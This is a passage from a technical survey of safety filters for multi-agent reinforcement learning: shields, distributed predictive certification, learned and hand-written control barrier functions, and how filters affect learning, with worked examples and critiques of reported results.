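1. Assume that every agent takes its learned action, and compute the next state.
2. Simulate full braking from there. If every agent comes to rest safely, execute the actions.
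3. Otherwise, switch the agents that would fail to the backup policy, and return to step 2 with the new combination.
4. If the simulation still fails but identifies no further agent to switch, make all agents brake.

The repetition is necessary because one agent's braking can endanger others. In an example by Zhang and colleagues, the middle of three robots has to brake for an obstacle, which puts it in the path of the robot on its right. That robot must then brake too, but the one on the left can continue. Finding the combination with the fewest braking agents could require testing all 2ᴺ combinations for N agents, or 1,024 for ten agents. The greedy procedure needs at most N + 1 simulations, or 11 for ten agents, though it may brake more agents than necessary.

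The safety theorem follows by induction. The team starts in a stable state, which is recoverable. Suppose the present state is recoverable. If MAMPS accepts a combination in step 2, it has checked by simulation that the next state is recoverable. If all agents brake instead, they take the first step of a manoeuvre known to end safely, and can complete the rest from the next state. Either way, the next state is recoverable. This is the same argument as for the predictive filter, with a fixed manoeuvre in place of an optimised plan.

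Zhang and colleagues tested teams of three and four simulated robots among three or four obstacles, over 500 runs per setting. With four robots and four obstacles, a robot following the learned policy without a shield avoided collisions in fewer than half of its runs, even though its training had penalised collisions. Both shields prevented every collision. Robots reached their goals far more often under MAMPS than under the simple shield, in many settings about ten times as often.

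With three robots, MAMPS came close to the unshielded policy's success rate, but with four it fell well short. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this gap and suggest that the robots brake more because they encounter each other more often. The comparison somewhat overstates the loss, because an unshielded robot that collided could still count as having reached its goal. The backup policy, which only brakes, probably also contributes to the gap. The robots could move at up to 3 units per second and brake at 1 unit per second squared, so stopping from top speed took 4.5 units in an arena only 2 units wide. A backup policy that could also steer would make more states recoverable.

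The proof for MAMPS requires the real next state to equal the simulated one, which leaves no margin for disturbances. This is the first assumption to fail on any physical robot. The shield also needs the full state of the team and control over every agent, so it is effectively a central controller.

### Certifying machines that push on one another

Robots in a warehouse affect each other mainly through the risk of collision. In a power grid, or a row of masses linked by springs, each machine's state directly changes its neighbours' states. Muntwiler, Wabersich and colleagues (2019), in *Distributed Model Predictive Safety Certification for Learning-based Control*, extended the predictive filter to such systems when the dynamics are linear:

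xᵢ(t + 1) = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼxⱼ(t) + Bᵢuᵢ(t) + Gᵢwᵢ(t).

The sum runs over machine i and its neighbours, and the disturbance wᵢ can take any value in a known bounded set. The filter plans for an undisturbed copy of the system, and a feedback law steers the real machines back towards the plan. The designer computes a set of deviations from the plan, called a tube, that the feedback keeps the system inside under any permitted disturbance. The plan must satisfy tightened constraints, the original ones shrunk by the width of the tube, so that the real state meets the original constraints.

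As an invented example, suppose feedback halves a machine's deviation from its plan at each step and a disturbance adds up to 5 cm. A deviation of at most 10 cm then stays at most 10 cm, since 5 + 5 = 10, so the plan must stay within 90 cm to respect a position limit of 1 m. If two neighbours also each pass on 10% of their own deviation, and all deviations are at most r, a machine's next deviation can reach 0.7r + 5 cm. This stays within r only if r is at least 16.7 cm, so the coupling tightens the limit on each machine's plan by almost another 7 cm.

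The proof again shifts the old plan and appends the terminal controller. A disturbance moves the real state away from the plan, but the tube limits how far, so the shifted plan remains valid. Neighbouring machines solve the joint problem without a central computer by exchanging their states and then repeatedly exchanging intermediate results until their plans agree.

The machines also have to divide the tube, because it limits their combined deviation. A machine with a larger share has more freedom to follow its learner, but the combined shares must not exceed a fixed total. Since no machine can observe the total, Muntwiler and colleagues use a stricter rule that each machine can check with its neighbours. The rule is safe but often rigid. In a ring of five machines, it allows no redistribution. In a chain of nine, its equations imply that machines 2, 4, 6 and 8 can never negotiate a larger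 share.

Muntwiler and colleagues tested their safety filter on a chain of nine masses. Mass 2 could move only 10 cm to one side, while the others could move 1 m. Without the filter, a controller overshot the 10 cm limit. The filter slowed the mass in time and left mass 8's actions unchanged. An earlier design method had found no tube (the region around the planned trajectory in which the system is guaranteed to stay) narrow enough for this limit, so they optimised the feedback and the tube together. Across 20 starting positions, two controllers that were unsafe on their own performed better on the control objective with the filter than a conventional controller designed to respect the constraints.

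The first assumption to fail here is that the machines finish computing in time. All the simulations ran on one computer and left out message delays, while real machines would have to reach agreement within each control step, which was 0.2 s in this test. The old plan is also a less reliable fallback than for a single machine, because it is valid only if the neighbours follow their old plans too. *Distributed Predictive Control Barrier Functions* (2026) points out that existing distributed filters may find no solution when machines join or leave the network, and proposes a distributed version of the recovery mode described above.

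*Distributed Safe Learning using an Invariance-based Safety Framework* (Carron, Sieber and Zeilinger, 2020) moves most of the computation to the design stage. It assumes linear dynamics with unknown parameters in a known range, such as a damping coefficient within 20% of its nominal value. Before operation, the designer computes ellipsoids in the joint state space. Each ellipsoid is a safe set that its own feedback law keeps invariant for every parameter value in the range. During operation, the team applies the learner's actions if the predicted next state lies in one of the ellipsoids for all these values. Otherwise, it uses the feedback law of an ellipsoid that contains the current state, choosing the law that changes the learner's actions least.

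The joint state lies in an ellipsoid if the agents' terms, one from each agent, add up to at most 1. Three agents with terms of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2 pass this check, although the first would fail if each had a fixed limit of one third. The agents find the total by repeatedly averaging their terms with their neighbours'. This online work is light, but it takes time because information has to pass from neighbour to neighbour. The larger test by Carron and colleagues used a line of 25 agents, where information needs 24 hops to get from one end to the other.

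The filter kept the 25 agents within their limits while an exploration algorithm drove some of them towards or beyond the edge. In a test with three agents, learning took about as many iterations with the filter as without it. The first assumption to fail is the safe start, because the ellipsoids cover only part of the region that meets the constraints, and the team has no certified backup outside them. Each run in the three-agent test started at a random position within the constraints, which could be outside every ellipsoid, although no violations occurred. An external disturbance can also move the team out of every ellipsoid, because the method allows for wrong parameters but not for disturbances.

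### Shields computed from a finite model

If the designer can describe the system with a finite number of states, a program can compute the safe joint actions for every state in advance. It starts with all states that meet the constraints. It then removes every state in which no joint action is certain to lead to a remaining state, and repeats this step until it finds no more states to remove. The remaining states form the largest invariant safe set of the finite model. The shield permits exactly the joint actions that are certain to keep the team in this set.

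Suppose a robot is approaching a wall on a grid. At each step it can change its speed by at most one cell per step, and then it moves. If it has no free cells left and a speed of 2, it must crash, so the first round removes this state. If it has two free cells and a speed of 3, the best it can do is slow to 2, which leads to the state just removed, so the second round removes this state too. If it has three free cells and a speed of 3, it can still stop in time, so this state remains.

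The computation treats every outcome with a positive probability as possible, which produces a hard constraint but can be too strict. In the earlier drone missions, each move had a 5% chance of failing. No amount of fuel is enough for a run in which every move fails, so a shield with this model would never let a drone leave its base. Shields suit problems where the designer can rule out the worst outcomes.

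*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2021) introduced centralized and factored shields for teams of learning agents. Each factored shield monitors part of the space, so an agent that crosses a border must leave one shield and join another. If the new shield classifies the move as unsafe, the agent stays where it is. *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that agents got stuck at these borders because neighboring shields did not share information and blocked safe moves.

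### Two cars at a junction

Two cars at a junction face the same problem as the two robots at the doorway. Each can go or wait, and of the four joint actions only (go, go) is unsafe. A central shield permits the other three and lets the learner choose among them. Without communication, each car needs its own list of permitted actions, and every combination from the two lists must be safe. At most one list can therefore contain "go", and someone must decide in advance which one. For the same reason, a product policy that meets the hard constraint must make one car wait with certainty whenever the other might go.

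A filter can avoid assigning priority by permitting only actions that are safe whatever the other car does, but then both cars wait and neither ever crosses. *Distributed Risk-Sensitive Safety Filters for Uncertain Discrete-Time Systems* (2025) applies this kind of worst-case reasoning to continuous dynamics. It keeps the whole team safe as long as each agent finds a permitted action, but an agent may find none even where a central filter would find one. This would happen at the junction if a lorry were about to hit car 2 from behind. Only (wait, go) would then be safe, and neither car could be sure that the other would choose its action from that pair.

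*Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2022) gives an algorithm that derives such lists from a central shield. For each state, the algorithm starts with one safe joint action, such as (wait, wait), and then tries to add individual actions one at a time. Adding "go" for car 1 allows only one new joint action, (go, wait), which is safe. Adding "go" for car 2 would then allow (go, go), which is unsafe, so the algorithm rejects it. Car 1 has right of way in this state only because the algorithm considered it first. The algorithm can give car 2 priority in another state, so the cars could take turns if the state included a clock that both can read.

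Each agent must also be able to track the shield's state from its own observations, so the algorithm rejects actions that would leave an agent unable to tell which state comes next. Melcer and colleagues prove that if the central shield is correct, the separate shields enforce the same specification without communication.

### What decentralised shields achieved

Melcer and colleagues tested pairs of agents that had to swap places on four small maps. The central shield permitted an average of 23.30 of the 25 joint actions per state, and the decentralised shields permitted 22.07, so fixing priorities in advance removed few options. A later poster by Melcer (2024) reports that shielded agents had no collisions during training or evaluation, while unshielded agents had thousands during training.

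Melcer and colleagues conclude that neither kind of shield consistently produced higher returns, but in some settings agents with decentralised shields did worse. With random starting positions, they had returns of 80 instead of 88 on one map and 73 instead of 78 on another, differences of more than two standard errors. In a separate task with momentum, where agents saw positions but not speeds, agents with decentralised shields did better than those with a central one. Unshielded agents in that task caused about 116 violations in 100 test runs from random starts.

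These results all concern two agents, yet the central shield for the maps had 71,130 states before simplification. The number of states tends to grow exponentially with the number of agents, so computing the central shield is the first step to fail for larger teams. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) avoids the central shield by computing a shield for each agent directly. In its example, up to ten cars drive in a line, and each must keep its distance from the car in front. Only the rearmost car can guarantee this alone, because any other car could be hit from behind and become uncontrollable. The designer therefore computes the rearmost car's shield first, then computes the next car's shield assuming that the car behind won't hit it, and so on up the line. Each shield involves three variables, two speeds and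 a distance, instead of the 19 that describe ten cars. Across the case studies, this cut the computation from hours to seconds.

The chain of assumptions must not be circular, which rules out teams whose members depend on each other. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, remove this restriction by checking all agents' commitments together. In one task, two agents hold doors open by standing on plates while a third runs through. Shields without commitments keep the runner out, because a holder might step off its plate. If the holders' shields stop them from leaving before the runner reaches the goal, the runner's shield can let it pass.

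Adalat and colleagues' program computes a library of such sets of commitments before training, and a selection algorithm then tries them and favours those that earn high returns. Every set is safe, so the team can switch sets between runs without risk. If the library contains a set that permits the best safe policy, using separate shields does not, in principle, lower the best return the team can safely earn, but they do not prove that the selection algorithm finds that set. At the junction, the library could contain both "car 1 waits" and "car 2 waits", and the team would learn which is better.

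However a designer computes the shields, the proof holds only for the finite model, and the assumption most likely to fail for a small team is that this model is accurate. Melcer and colleagues wrote several versions of their models with subtle but serious bugs before they arrived at correct ones. Their method also required all agents to observe the same safety-relevant information. *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2024) aims to remove this restriction. *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis) learns the shield itself, without being given a model or a safety specification in advance. This eliminates the hand-written model and its bugs, but without a model no proof can cover joint actions that the agents have not yet tried.

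## Barrier functions that keep agents apart

A shield lists the safe joint actions for every state, and for two agents on small maps this already took 71,130 states. A barrier function replaces the list with a formula that gives each state a number h, such as the gap between two agents. A filter then allows only actions that keep h from falling too fast. To check an action, the filter evaluates one inequality for each pair of agents, without simulating the future.

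### How fast the gap may shrink

Let h be zero or positive in the states where the designer wants to keep the system, and negative elsewhere. The barrier condition is

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant that the designer chooses. With α = 2 per second, a gap of 2 m may shrink at up to 4 m/s and a gap of 10 cm at up to 0.2 m/s. A gap of zero may not shrink at all.

The condition keeps h from turning negative because the product e^(αt)h changes at the rate e^(αt)(dh/dt + αh), which the condition keeps at zero or above. The product therefore never drops below its starting value h(0), so h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−αt) at all times, and h stays at zero or above if it starts there. The states with h ≥ 0 form an invariant safe set, as long as each of them has an action that satisfies the condition. The definition of a barrier function requires such actions to exist, but this is usually the hardest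 part to establish, and a formula that merely measures distance may not meet the requirement.

A controller that acts in discrete steps needs a different version:

h(xₖ₊₁) ≥ (1 − a)h(xₖ), with a between 0 and 1.

After k steps, h is at least (1 − a)ᵏh(x₀), so h stays nonnegative if it starts nonnegative. With a = 0, h cannot decrease, and with a = 1 it can drop to zero in one step. If a were larger than 1, the factor 1 − a would be negative, and the condition would allow a step across the boundary.

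### The smallest change to the proposed actions

In most vehicle models, the state changes at a rate that is linear in the action, ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u. The rate dh/dt is then linear in the actions too. If the learner proposes the action ûᵢ for agent i, the filter looks for the permitted actions closest to the proposals:

minimise Σ ‖uᵢ − ûᵢ‖², subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh and uᵢ ∈ U for every agent i.

This is a quadratic program, meaning that it minimises a sum of squares under linear constraints, and standard solvers handle it quickly. The predictive filter in the previous section also minimised the change to the learner's action, but it had to find a whole plan at every step.

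For example, suppose two agents on a line are h = 0.5 m apart, α = 2 per second, and each action directly sets an agent's speed. Each agent proposes to drive towards the other at 1.5 m/s. The gap would then shrink at 3 m/s, but the condition limits this rate to αh = 1 m/s, so the two speeds must be cut by a total of 2 m/s. Taking all of this from one agent would make the objective 2² = 4, while taking 1 m/s from each makes it 1² + 1² = 2. The filter therefore cuts each speed to 0.5 m/s.

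Without the filter, the agents would collide after 0.17 s. With it, the gap follows 0.5e^(−2t), which is 18 cm after half a second and 7 cm after one second. As the agents approached the starting gap of 0.5 m, the filter would have first intervened at 1.5 m, because the condition permits the full 3 m/s at any larger gap. With a small α such as 0.2, the filter would intervene from 15 m, which makes the team slow. With a large α such as 20, it would intervene only from 15 cm, which leaves all the braking to the last moment.

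### One constraint for each pair

A team of N agents needs a separate h for each of its N(N − 1)/2 pairs, which gives 190 constraints for 20 agents and 523,776 for 1,024. Most of these constraints have no effect at any given moment. If no agent can exceed 1.5 m/s and α = 2, a pair more than 1.5 m apart cannot violate its constraint however the two agents move, so each agent needs to consider only the neighbours within that distance.

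The remaining constraints still link the agents' actions, so one computer has to solve for the whole team. In tests for *GCBF+*, Zhang, So and colleagues (2024) found that this joint program became too slow beyond 32 agents. They also tested a decentralised version, following Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2017), in which each agent takes half of each constraint it shares with another agent. Agents i and j must each keep their own contribution to dh/dt at or above −½αh, and the two halves add up to the full condition. In the example, each agent may approach the other at no more than ½ × 2 × 0.5 = 0.5 m/s. Each agent in a team of twenty then solves a small program with at most 19 constraints on its own action, and it needs no messages if it can observe its neighbours.

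Decentralised shields gave one of the two cars at the junction the right of way. The split instead gives each car a limit that is safe whatever the other does within its own limit, so both may move, but slowly. Like the fixed right of way, this restricts the agents more than safety requires. Suppose agent 1 proposes to drive at 1.5 m/s and agent 2 proposes to stand still. The joint program would let agent 1 drive at 1.25 m/s while agent 2 backs away at 0.25 m/s. Under the split, agent 1 has to slow to 0.5 m/s because half of the allowance is reserved for agent 2, which isn't using it.

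When avoiding an obstacle, the agent must satisfy the whole constraint by itself instead of only half. It would also have to do this near a teammate that does not satisfy its own half, a case discussed in a later section.

### When the action is an acceleration

Real machines use motors and brakes to control their acceleration rather than setting their speed directly, and the speed then changes the gap. This means dh/dt depends only on the present speeds, so the action cannot change it instantly and the barrier condition places no limit on the action. *HMARL-CBF* (Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues, 2025) defines the relative degree of h as the number of times you must differentiate h before the action appears. When h is the gap and the action is an acceleration, the relative degree is 2.

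The standard remedy applies the same idea twice. Let c be the closing speed, so that dh/dt = −c, and define a second function

h₂ = dh/dt + α₁h = α₁h − c.

Requiring h₂ ≥ 0 is the old barrier condition. The filter can enforce a further barrier condition on h₂ itself, dh₂/dt ≥ −α₂h₂, because this one contains the accelerations. If h₂ starts at zero or above, it stays there, and then h does too. However, this starting condition is stricter than before. The two agents that approach each other at 1.5 m/s with a gap of 0.5 m have h₂ = 2 × 0.5 − 3 = −2, so the proof doesn't cover them. The filter has to start braking while they are still further apart.

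Limited brakes can leave the quadratic program without a solution. Suppose that two agents with brakes of 6 m/s² each drive toward each other at 4 m/s, with a gap of 4 m and α₁ = 2. Then h₂ = 0, and the condition requires the closing speed of 8 m/s to fall at 16 m/s², or 8 m/s² per agent, which is more than their brakes allow. The agents can still avoid a collision, because together they need only 2.67 m to stop, but the formula is not a valid barrier function for these brakes. Reducing α₁ to 1.5 would fix this for speeds up to 4 m/s but require larger gaps. The problem would return at higher speeds, because the permitted speed grows in proportion to the gap while the stopping distance grows with the square of the speed.

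A better formula accounts for stopping distance. If two agents are a distance d apart and each can decelerate at up to b, they can stop in time by both braking fully, provided their closing speed c is at most √(4bd). The designer can therefore use h = √(4bd) − c. For d = 0.67 m and b = 6 m/s², this permits a closing speed of up to 4 m/s, which matches the braking example in the first section.

Even this formula can fail in a group. Suppose a robot in a queue has a slow robot ahead of it and a fast one behind. Its half of the front constraint may require it to brake while its half of the rear constraint requires it to speed up, so no action satisfies both. A central program could avoid this conflict by assigning all the rear braking to the robot behind. Agents that set their speed directly never have this problem, because standing still satisfies every half constraint.

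In the scheme of Wang and colleagues, an agent brakes as hard as it can when it has no solution. Zhang and colleagues ran this version as a comparison in their GCBF+ study. Almost all agents avoided collisions, but few reached their goals, because they kept having to brake.

### Finite time steps

Some agents in that comparison collided, although Wang and colleagues had proved the scheme safe. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the length of the time step was the cause. The proof needs the condition to hold at every instant, but a computer chooses an action and holds it until the next step.

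In the earlier example, the filter allows each agent to approach the other at 0.5 m/s when the gap is 0.5 m. If the controller updates every 0.1 s, the gap shrinks by 20% per step and stays positive. If it updates every 0.6 s, the agents together cover 0.6 m before the next update and collide. Holding the action for a time Δ turns the continuous condition into the discrete one with a = αΔ. Here α is 2 per second, so a 0.6 s step gives a = 1.2, which is above the limit of 1. For agents that set their speed directly, a step shorter than 1/α is enough to prevent this. For agents that control their acceleration, the condition can hold at the start of a step and fail before its end, so the designer needs to add a margin.

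Imposing the discrete condition directly would avoid this error. But the next state is usually a nonlinear function of the action, so the filter's optimization problem is no longer a quadratic program and can be hard to solve in time.

### Deadlock

If the two agents in the example meet in a corridor and each has its goal behind the other, the filter lets them approach each other ever more slowly. The gap shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, so every constraint always holds, but neither agent reaches its goal.

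Agents can block each other even in open space. If they meet exactly head-on, the constraint limits only their motion along the line between them. The smallest change to their proposed actions is then to slow down, and adding sideways movement would make the change larger. The filter minimizes only how far the present action deviates from the proposal, so it doesn't penalize standing still, however long it lasts. For the agents to get past each other, the controller has to propose a different action for at least one of them.

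### Learning the barrier from examples

A small drone has about twelve state variables, and its motors limit what it can do in each state. There is no general method for writing down a valid h for a team of such drones. In *Learning Safe Multi-Agent Control with Decentralized Neural Barrier Certificates*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks to find one. Each agent has two networks, one for h and one for the policy, and both take its own state and its neighbours' states as input. A pooling step makes the output independent of the order of the neighbours and lets their number vary.

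The training penalises three kinds of error in the sampled states:

- h falls below a small positive margin in a state where the agents may start.
- h is not clearly negative in a dangerous state.
- h is non-negative, but the policy lets it fall faster than the barrier condition permits.

Another term pulls the policy towards a conventional controller that drives straight to the goal. The two networks learn together, so the policy can adapt to the barrier and the barrier can adapt to what the policy can do.

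Qin and colleagues prove that if all agents start with h ≥ 0 and the three requirements hold for every agent in every state, no agent ever enters the dangerous set. The argument is the exponential one from above, applied to each agent. Training, however, can check the requirements only in the states it samples. For all other states, they offer a generalisation bound. Let ε be the probability that a newly drawn trajectory of an agent violates the requirements somewhere. If training satisfied them on all z sampled trajectories with a margin γ, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every one of the N agents has

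ε ≤ μ[(log³z / γ²)R² + log(N log(4b/γ)/δ) / z].

Here R measures how flexible the networks are, b limits the size of the quantities involved, and μ is a constant. The bound shrinks as the number of trajectories grows, provided R shrinks fast enough. It cannot be calculated for a particular pair of networks because the value of μ is not specified.

A bound of this kind is much weaker than a certificate that is valid in every state. Such a certificate rules out violations from any starting point in the safe set, for runs of any length. If engineers instead ran a finished controller on 1,000 new, independent trajectories and found no violation, they could be 95% confident that the probability of a violation is below 0.3%, but they could not rule violations out. Such small risks add up over the agents of a large team and over the steps of a long run.

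The bound also requires new trajectories to come from the same distribution as the training data. The policy affects which states the agents visit, so each policy update changes that distribution. Qin and colleagues therefore alternated between collecting data with the current policy and updating the policy until the process converged. They expect the remaining difference to be negligible, but leave analyzing it to future work. Adding agents also changes the distribution, so the bound for an eight-agent team does not apply to a larger one.

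Qin and colleagues trained eight simulated drones and copied their networks to as many as 1,024 drones, enlarging the space to keep the density similar. In a maze, the safety rate was 99.99% with eight drones and 99.56% with 1,024. These rates depend on a correction during operation. Whenever an action violates the learned condition, the drone adjusts the action step by step until the violation disappears or the drone runs out of attempts. Without this correction, the safety rate with 1,024 drones was 97.4%.

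The safety rate in these experiments is the share of time that agents spend outside the dangerous set, averaged over the agents. A rate of 99.56% means that, on average, between four and five of the 1,024 drones are too close to something at any moment. The share of drones that get through a whole run without a violation could be much lower.

### One barrier for teams of any size

When a new neighbour comes into sensor range, the input to h changes abruptly, and h may jump below zero even though the condition held at every earlier moment. GCBF+ (GCBF stands for graph control barrier function) prevents this by requiring a neighbour's influence on h, and the slope of that influence, to go to zero as the neighbour's distance approaches the sensor range. Then h changes smoothly when agents enter or leave sensor range, and the exponential argument holds across the change.

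Zhang and colleagues prove on this basis that a single function h can certify a team of any size. Only a limited number of agents fit within sensor range without touching, so an agent's safe neighbourhood can't be more crowded in a team of a thousand than in a team of a hundred. If h satisfies the condition in every such neighbourhood, the number of agents further away doesn't matter.

The theorem assumes a valid h, which is hard to achieve when training with a small team. In the two-dimensional tests, the sensor range was ten times an agent's radius, which leaves room for more than 80 neighbours. Training used eight agents, so no agent had more than seven neighbours. The network therefore had to extrapolate to crowded neighbourhoods, where collisions are hardest to avoid.

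GCBF+ improves on earlier training methods in two ways. First, to avoid labelling states as safe when a collision is inevitable, it simulates the current policy and labels a state safe only if the agent has no collision in the next T steps. T was 32, or about one second, for all but the simplest dynamics. The safety rate dropped when T was 4.

The other improvement addresses the conflict between safety and progress. Earlier methods trained the policy to stay close to a controller that heads for the goal and ignores collisions, so no policy could satisfy both parts of the training objective. GCBF+ first passes that controller's action through the quadratic program with the current h, then trains the policy to imitate the result. The program is needed only during training. Afterwards, each agent runs its own policy network without a filter. The next section examines the effects of this.

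Zhang and colleagues count an agent as safe only if it never collides during a run. This is stricter than measuring the share of time without a collision, as Qin and colleagues did. Zhang and colleagues increased the team from 8 to 1,024 agents in the same area. At that size, more than 80% of agents stayed safe, so up to 200 collided. With realistic drone dynamics, more than 55% of agents stayed safe and reached their goals, compared with fewer than 10% under an earlier version of the method.

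Density matters more than the number of agents. In a larger area with 128 obstacles, more than 98% of agents succeeded in teams of both 256 and 1,024. In the two-dimensional version of this test, the 1,024 agents had 16 times as much space as in the crowded test.

In the crowded tests, fewer GCBF+ agents reached their goals as the density rose, and Zhang and colleagues suspect deadlock. With a reinforcement learner that was rewarded for arriving and penalized for colliding, nearly all agents reached their goals at every density, but many more collided. The tests also included filters with a hand-written h, in which each agent took half of every constraint. With α = 0.1, these filters were about as safe as GCBF+, but far fewer agents arrived. With α = 1, the required actions exceeded the motors' limits, and the filters were less safe than GCBF+.

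Six real drones exchanged positions in 32 trials without a collision, but this result is still compatible with a failure rate of up to 9% at 95% confidence. Zhang and colleagues consider it difficult, if not impossible, to verify formally that the learned networks always keep the system safe.

### Barriers without a model

The quadratic program needs the dynamics f and g, and GCBF+ also needs a controller that can reach the goal. *Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2025) removes both requirements with DGPPO, a method that learns from a simulator without access to its equations.

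It obtains a barrier function by evaluating a policy. For any deterministic policy, H(x) is the smallest safety margin that will ever occur if the system starts in x and follows that policy. If H(x) ≥ 0, the policy never causes a violation from x, so it plays the same part as the backup policy in a shield. After each step under the policy, the minimum is taken over one moment fewer, so H never falls and the discrete barrier condition holds. Another policy may then act differently, as long as it keeps H from falling too fast.

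DGPPO estimates H with a neural network, in the way that reinforcement learners estimate returns. In each sampled situation, it checks whether the action violated the barrier condition. If it did, the update makes the violation less likely; otherwise, the update makes the policy better at its task. Only violations count, so a large margin in one state cannot compensate for a violation in another, whereas it can under the expected-cost constraint, which averages over states.

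The tests covered seven tasks in three simulators, mostly with three agents. With the same settings on every task, DGPPO kept the safety rate close to 100% and performed about as well as learners that ignored safety. Learners with fixed penalties needed different settings for different tasks. On one task, results were similar with five and seven agents. The constant a also had the effects the theory predicts. Agents were overcautious at a = 0 and unsafe at a = 1.2, and changing a between those values made little difference.

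The proof applies to the exact H, but the agents use an estimate of it. An estimate that is slightly too high near the boundary can admit a state from which the policy crashes. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the DGPPO guarantee requires the condition to hold in all states, which is hard to achieve by learning. The theory also leaves out random disturbances. The method doesn't protect the agents during training, so they have to be trained in a simulator.

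In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Through Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions* (AAMAS 2026), Deng, Li and colleagues train a policy for the task alone, freeze it, and then train a second network to add a correction to its actions. The correction imitates the output of a quadratic program. In their test, agents had to spread out over a set of landmarks without coming too close to each other or to the edge.

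| Method | Violation rate | Landmarks reached |
|---|---|---|
| Task policy without constraints | 31.2% | 84.8% |
| Penalty multipliers | 8.4% | 80.9% |
| Learned barrier correction | 3.3% | 82.9% |
| Restricted policy updates | 2.3% | 72.7% |

The correction removed about nine tenths of the violations and reduced performance only slightly. The paper's summary states that the method "consistently achieves zero-violation safety constraints", but a violation rate of 3.3% contradicts this. The proof of zero violations would require the learned condition to hold in every state, and training only makes errors rare. It is also unclear what the violation rate measures, because the text defines it as one minus the share of landmarks reached, which would give 17% for this method.

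### Fixed safety rules under a learned planner

Other researchers have returned to hand-written constraints, with learning used to prevent deadlock. Ahmad and colleagues use a learned policy to choose a skill for each vehicle and a quadratic program with a hand-written barrier to carry it out. Learning also tunes the program's parameters. Their safety theorem assumes that the program always has a solution, but it may have none when the vehicles' braking is limited. In simulated traffic, the success and safety rates were at least 95%.

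*Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) replaces the quadratic program with a direct formula. Each constraint gets a slack variable μ, equal to the remaining safety margin. The states and slack values for which this equality holds form a surface, the constraint manifold. The controller removes the part of each proposed action that would lead off this surface and keeps the part that moves along it. The slack can shrink only at a rate that goes to zero as μ does, so it never becomes negative. This limit on the rate is the barrier condition in another form. Computing the formula is much faster than solving a quadratic program at every step, and it cut the estimated training time from 137 hours to 9.

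A learned planner gives each agent a new intermediate goal every eight steps. Guo and colleagues tested how much each part contributes. The first figure in each cell is the percentage of agents that stayed safe for the whole run, and the second is the percentage that also reached their goals.

| Task | Goal-seeking controller alone | With manifold controller | With manifold controller and learned planner |
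|---|---|---|---|
| Covering a set of goals | 32 / 32 | 98 / 49 | 99.8 / 87 |
| Vehicles that steer like bicycles | 61 / 59 | 97 / 55 | 98.6 / 65 |
| Drones with simplified dynamics | 74 / 40 | 99.6 / 43 | 99.8 / 94 |

The manifold controller provides nearly all the safety, but on its own it leaves many agents stuck, and it lowered the success rate for the bicycle-like vehicles. The planner resolves many of these deadlocks because it can learn to send an agent on a detour. Safety doesn't depend on what the planner has learned, so it was high from the start of training. It also stayed close to 100% when Guo and colleagues trained planners with three agents and tested them with up to 21 agents or obstacles.

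Their theorem promises no violations at all, yet up to 2% of agents had one. Guo and colleagues attribute this to conditions that the theorem assumes and the experiments don't meet:

- The theorem is about continuous time, and the simulation moves in steps.
- Each agent takes only its nearest neighbours into account, three in these experiments. When another agent becomes one of the three, its constraint may start with an error.
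- Agents estimate the states of their neighbours from incomplete observations.
- An agent in the plane controls two quantities, so it can satisfy at most two constraints exactly when both are at their limit. In a crowd, three neighbours can be at the limit at once.

The proof has another weak point, because the theorem assumes only that agents can observe positions and velocities. To cancel the effect of its neighbours' movements, an agent has to know how fast each safety margin is changing. The margins in the experiments include a braking distance, which depends on the closing speed, so their rate of change depends on the neighbours' accelerations. A neighbour's acceleration is the action it is choosing at that same moment, which in turn depends on what the first agent does. Without messages, each agent would have to guess its neighbours' accelerations or allow for the worst case.

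## What safety filters do to learning and performance

A filter that prevents every accident can still make a team worse at its task, for example by leaving agents in deadlock. Many researchers also expect that filters may lengthen training and lead to a worse policy, because the filter can execute a different action from the one the learner proposed. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* points out that even a shield that blocks only what it must may block most actions. A policy that does not account for its filter can also keep proposing unsafe actions, so that control switches back and forth between the policy and the filter.

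*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a learner that both trains and operates with a safety filter can achieve as high a final return as the best safe policy, if the filter is permissive enough.

### The filtered decision process

The theorem concerns a hard constraint: with probability 1, the system must never enter a failure state. Let Ω* be the largest invariant safe set. In a state of Ω*, an action is safe if every next state it could lead to is also in Ω*. A perfect filter φ turns each proposed action a into an executed action φ(s, a) and meets two conditions in every state s of Ω*:

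- φ(s, a) is safe, whatever the learner proposes.
- φ(s, a) = a if a is already safe.

The filtered decision process is the Markov decision process the learner faces when the filter is treated as part of the environment. Its states are those in Ω*, and the learner may propose any action. When the learner proposes action a in state s, the reward and transition probabilities are those of executing φ(s, a).

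Oh and colleagues prove three claims:

- Learning is safe. The system stays in Ω* throughout training, whatever policies the learner tries.
- Convergence carries over. An algorithm that converges on ordinary Markov decision processes with bounded rewards also converges on the filtered one.
- The optimum is the same. A policy within ε of the best return in the filtered process is also within ε of the best safe policy when it runs through the same filter.

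Safety follows by induction, because every run starts in Ω* and every executed action keeps the system there. Convergence carries over because the filtered process is an ordinary Markov decision process, with fixed transition probabilities and bounded rewards.

For the optimum, compare the equations that define the best return V from each state. In the filtered process,

V(s) = maxₐ { r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E[V(s′)] },

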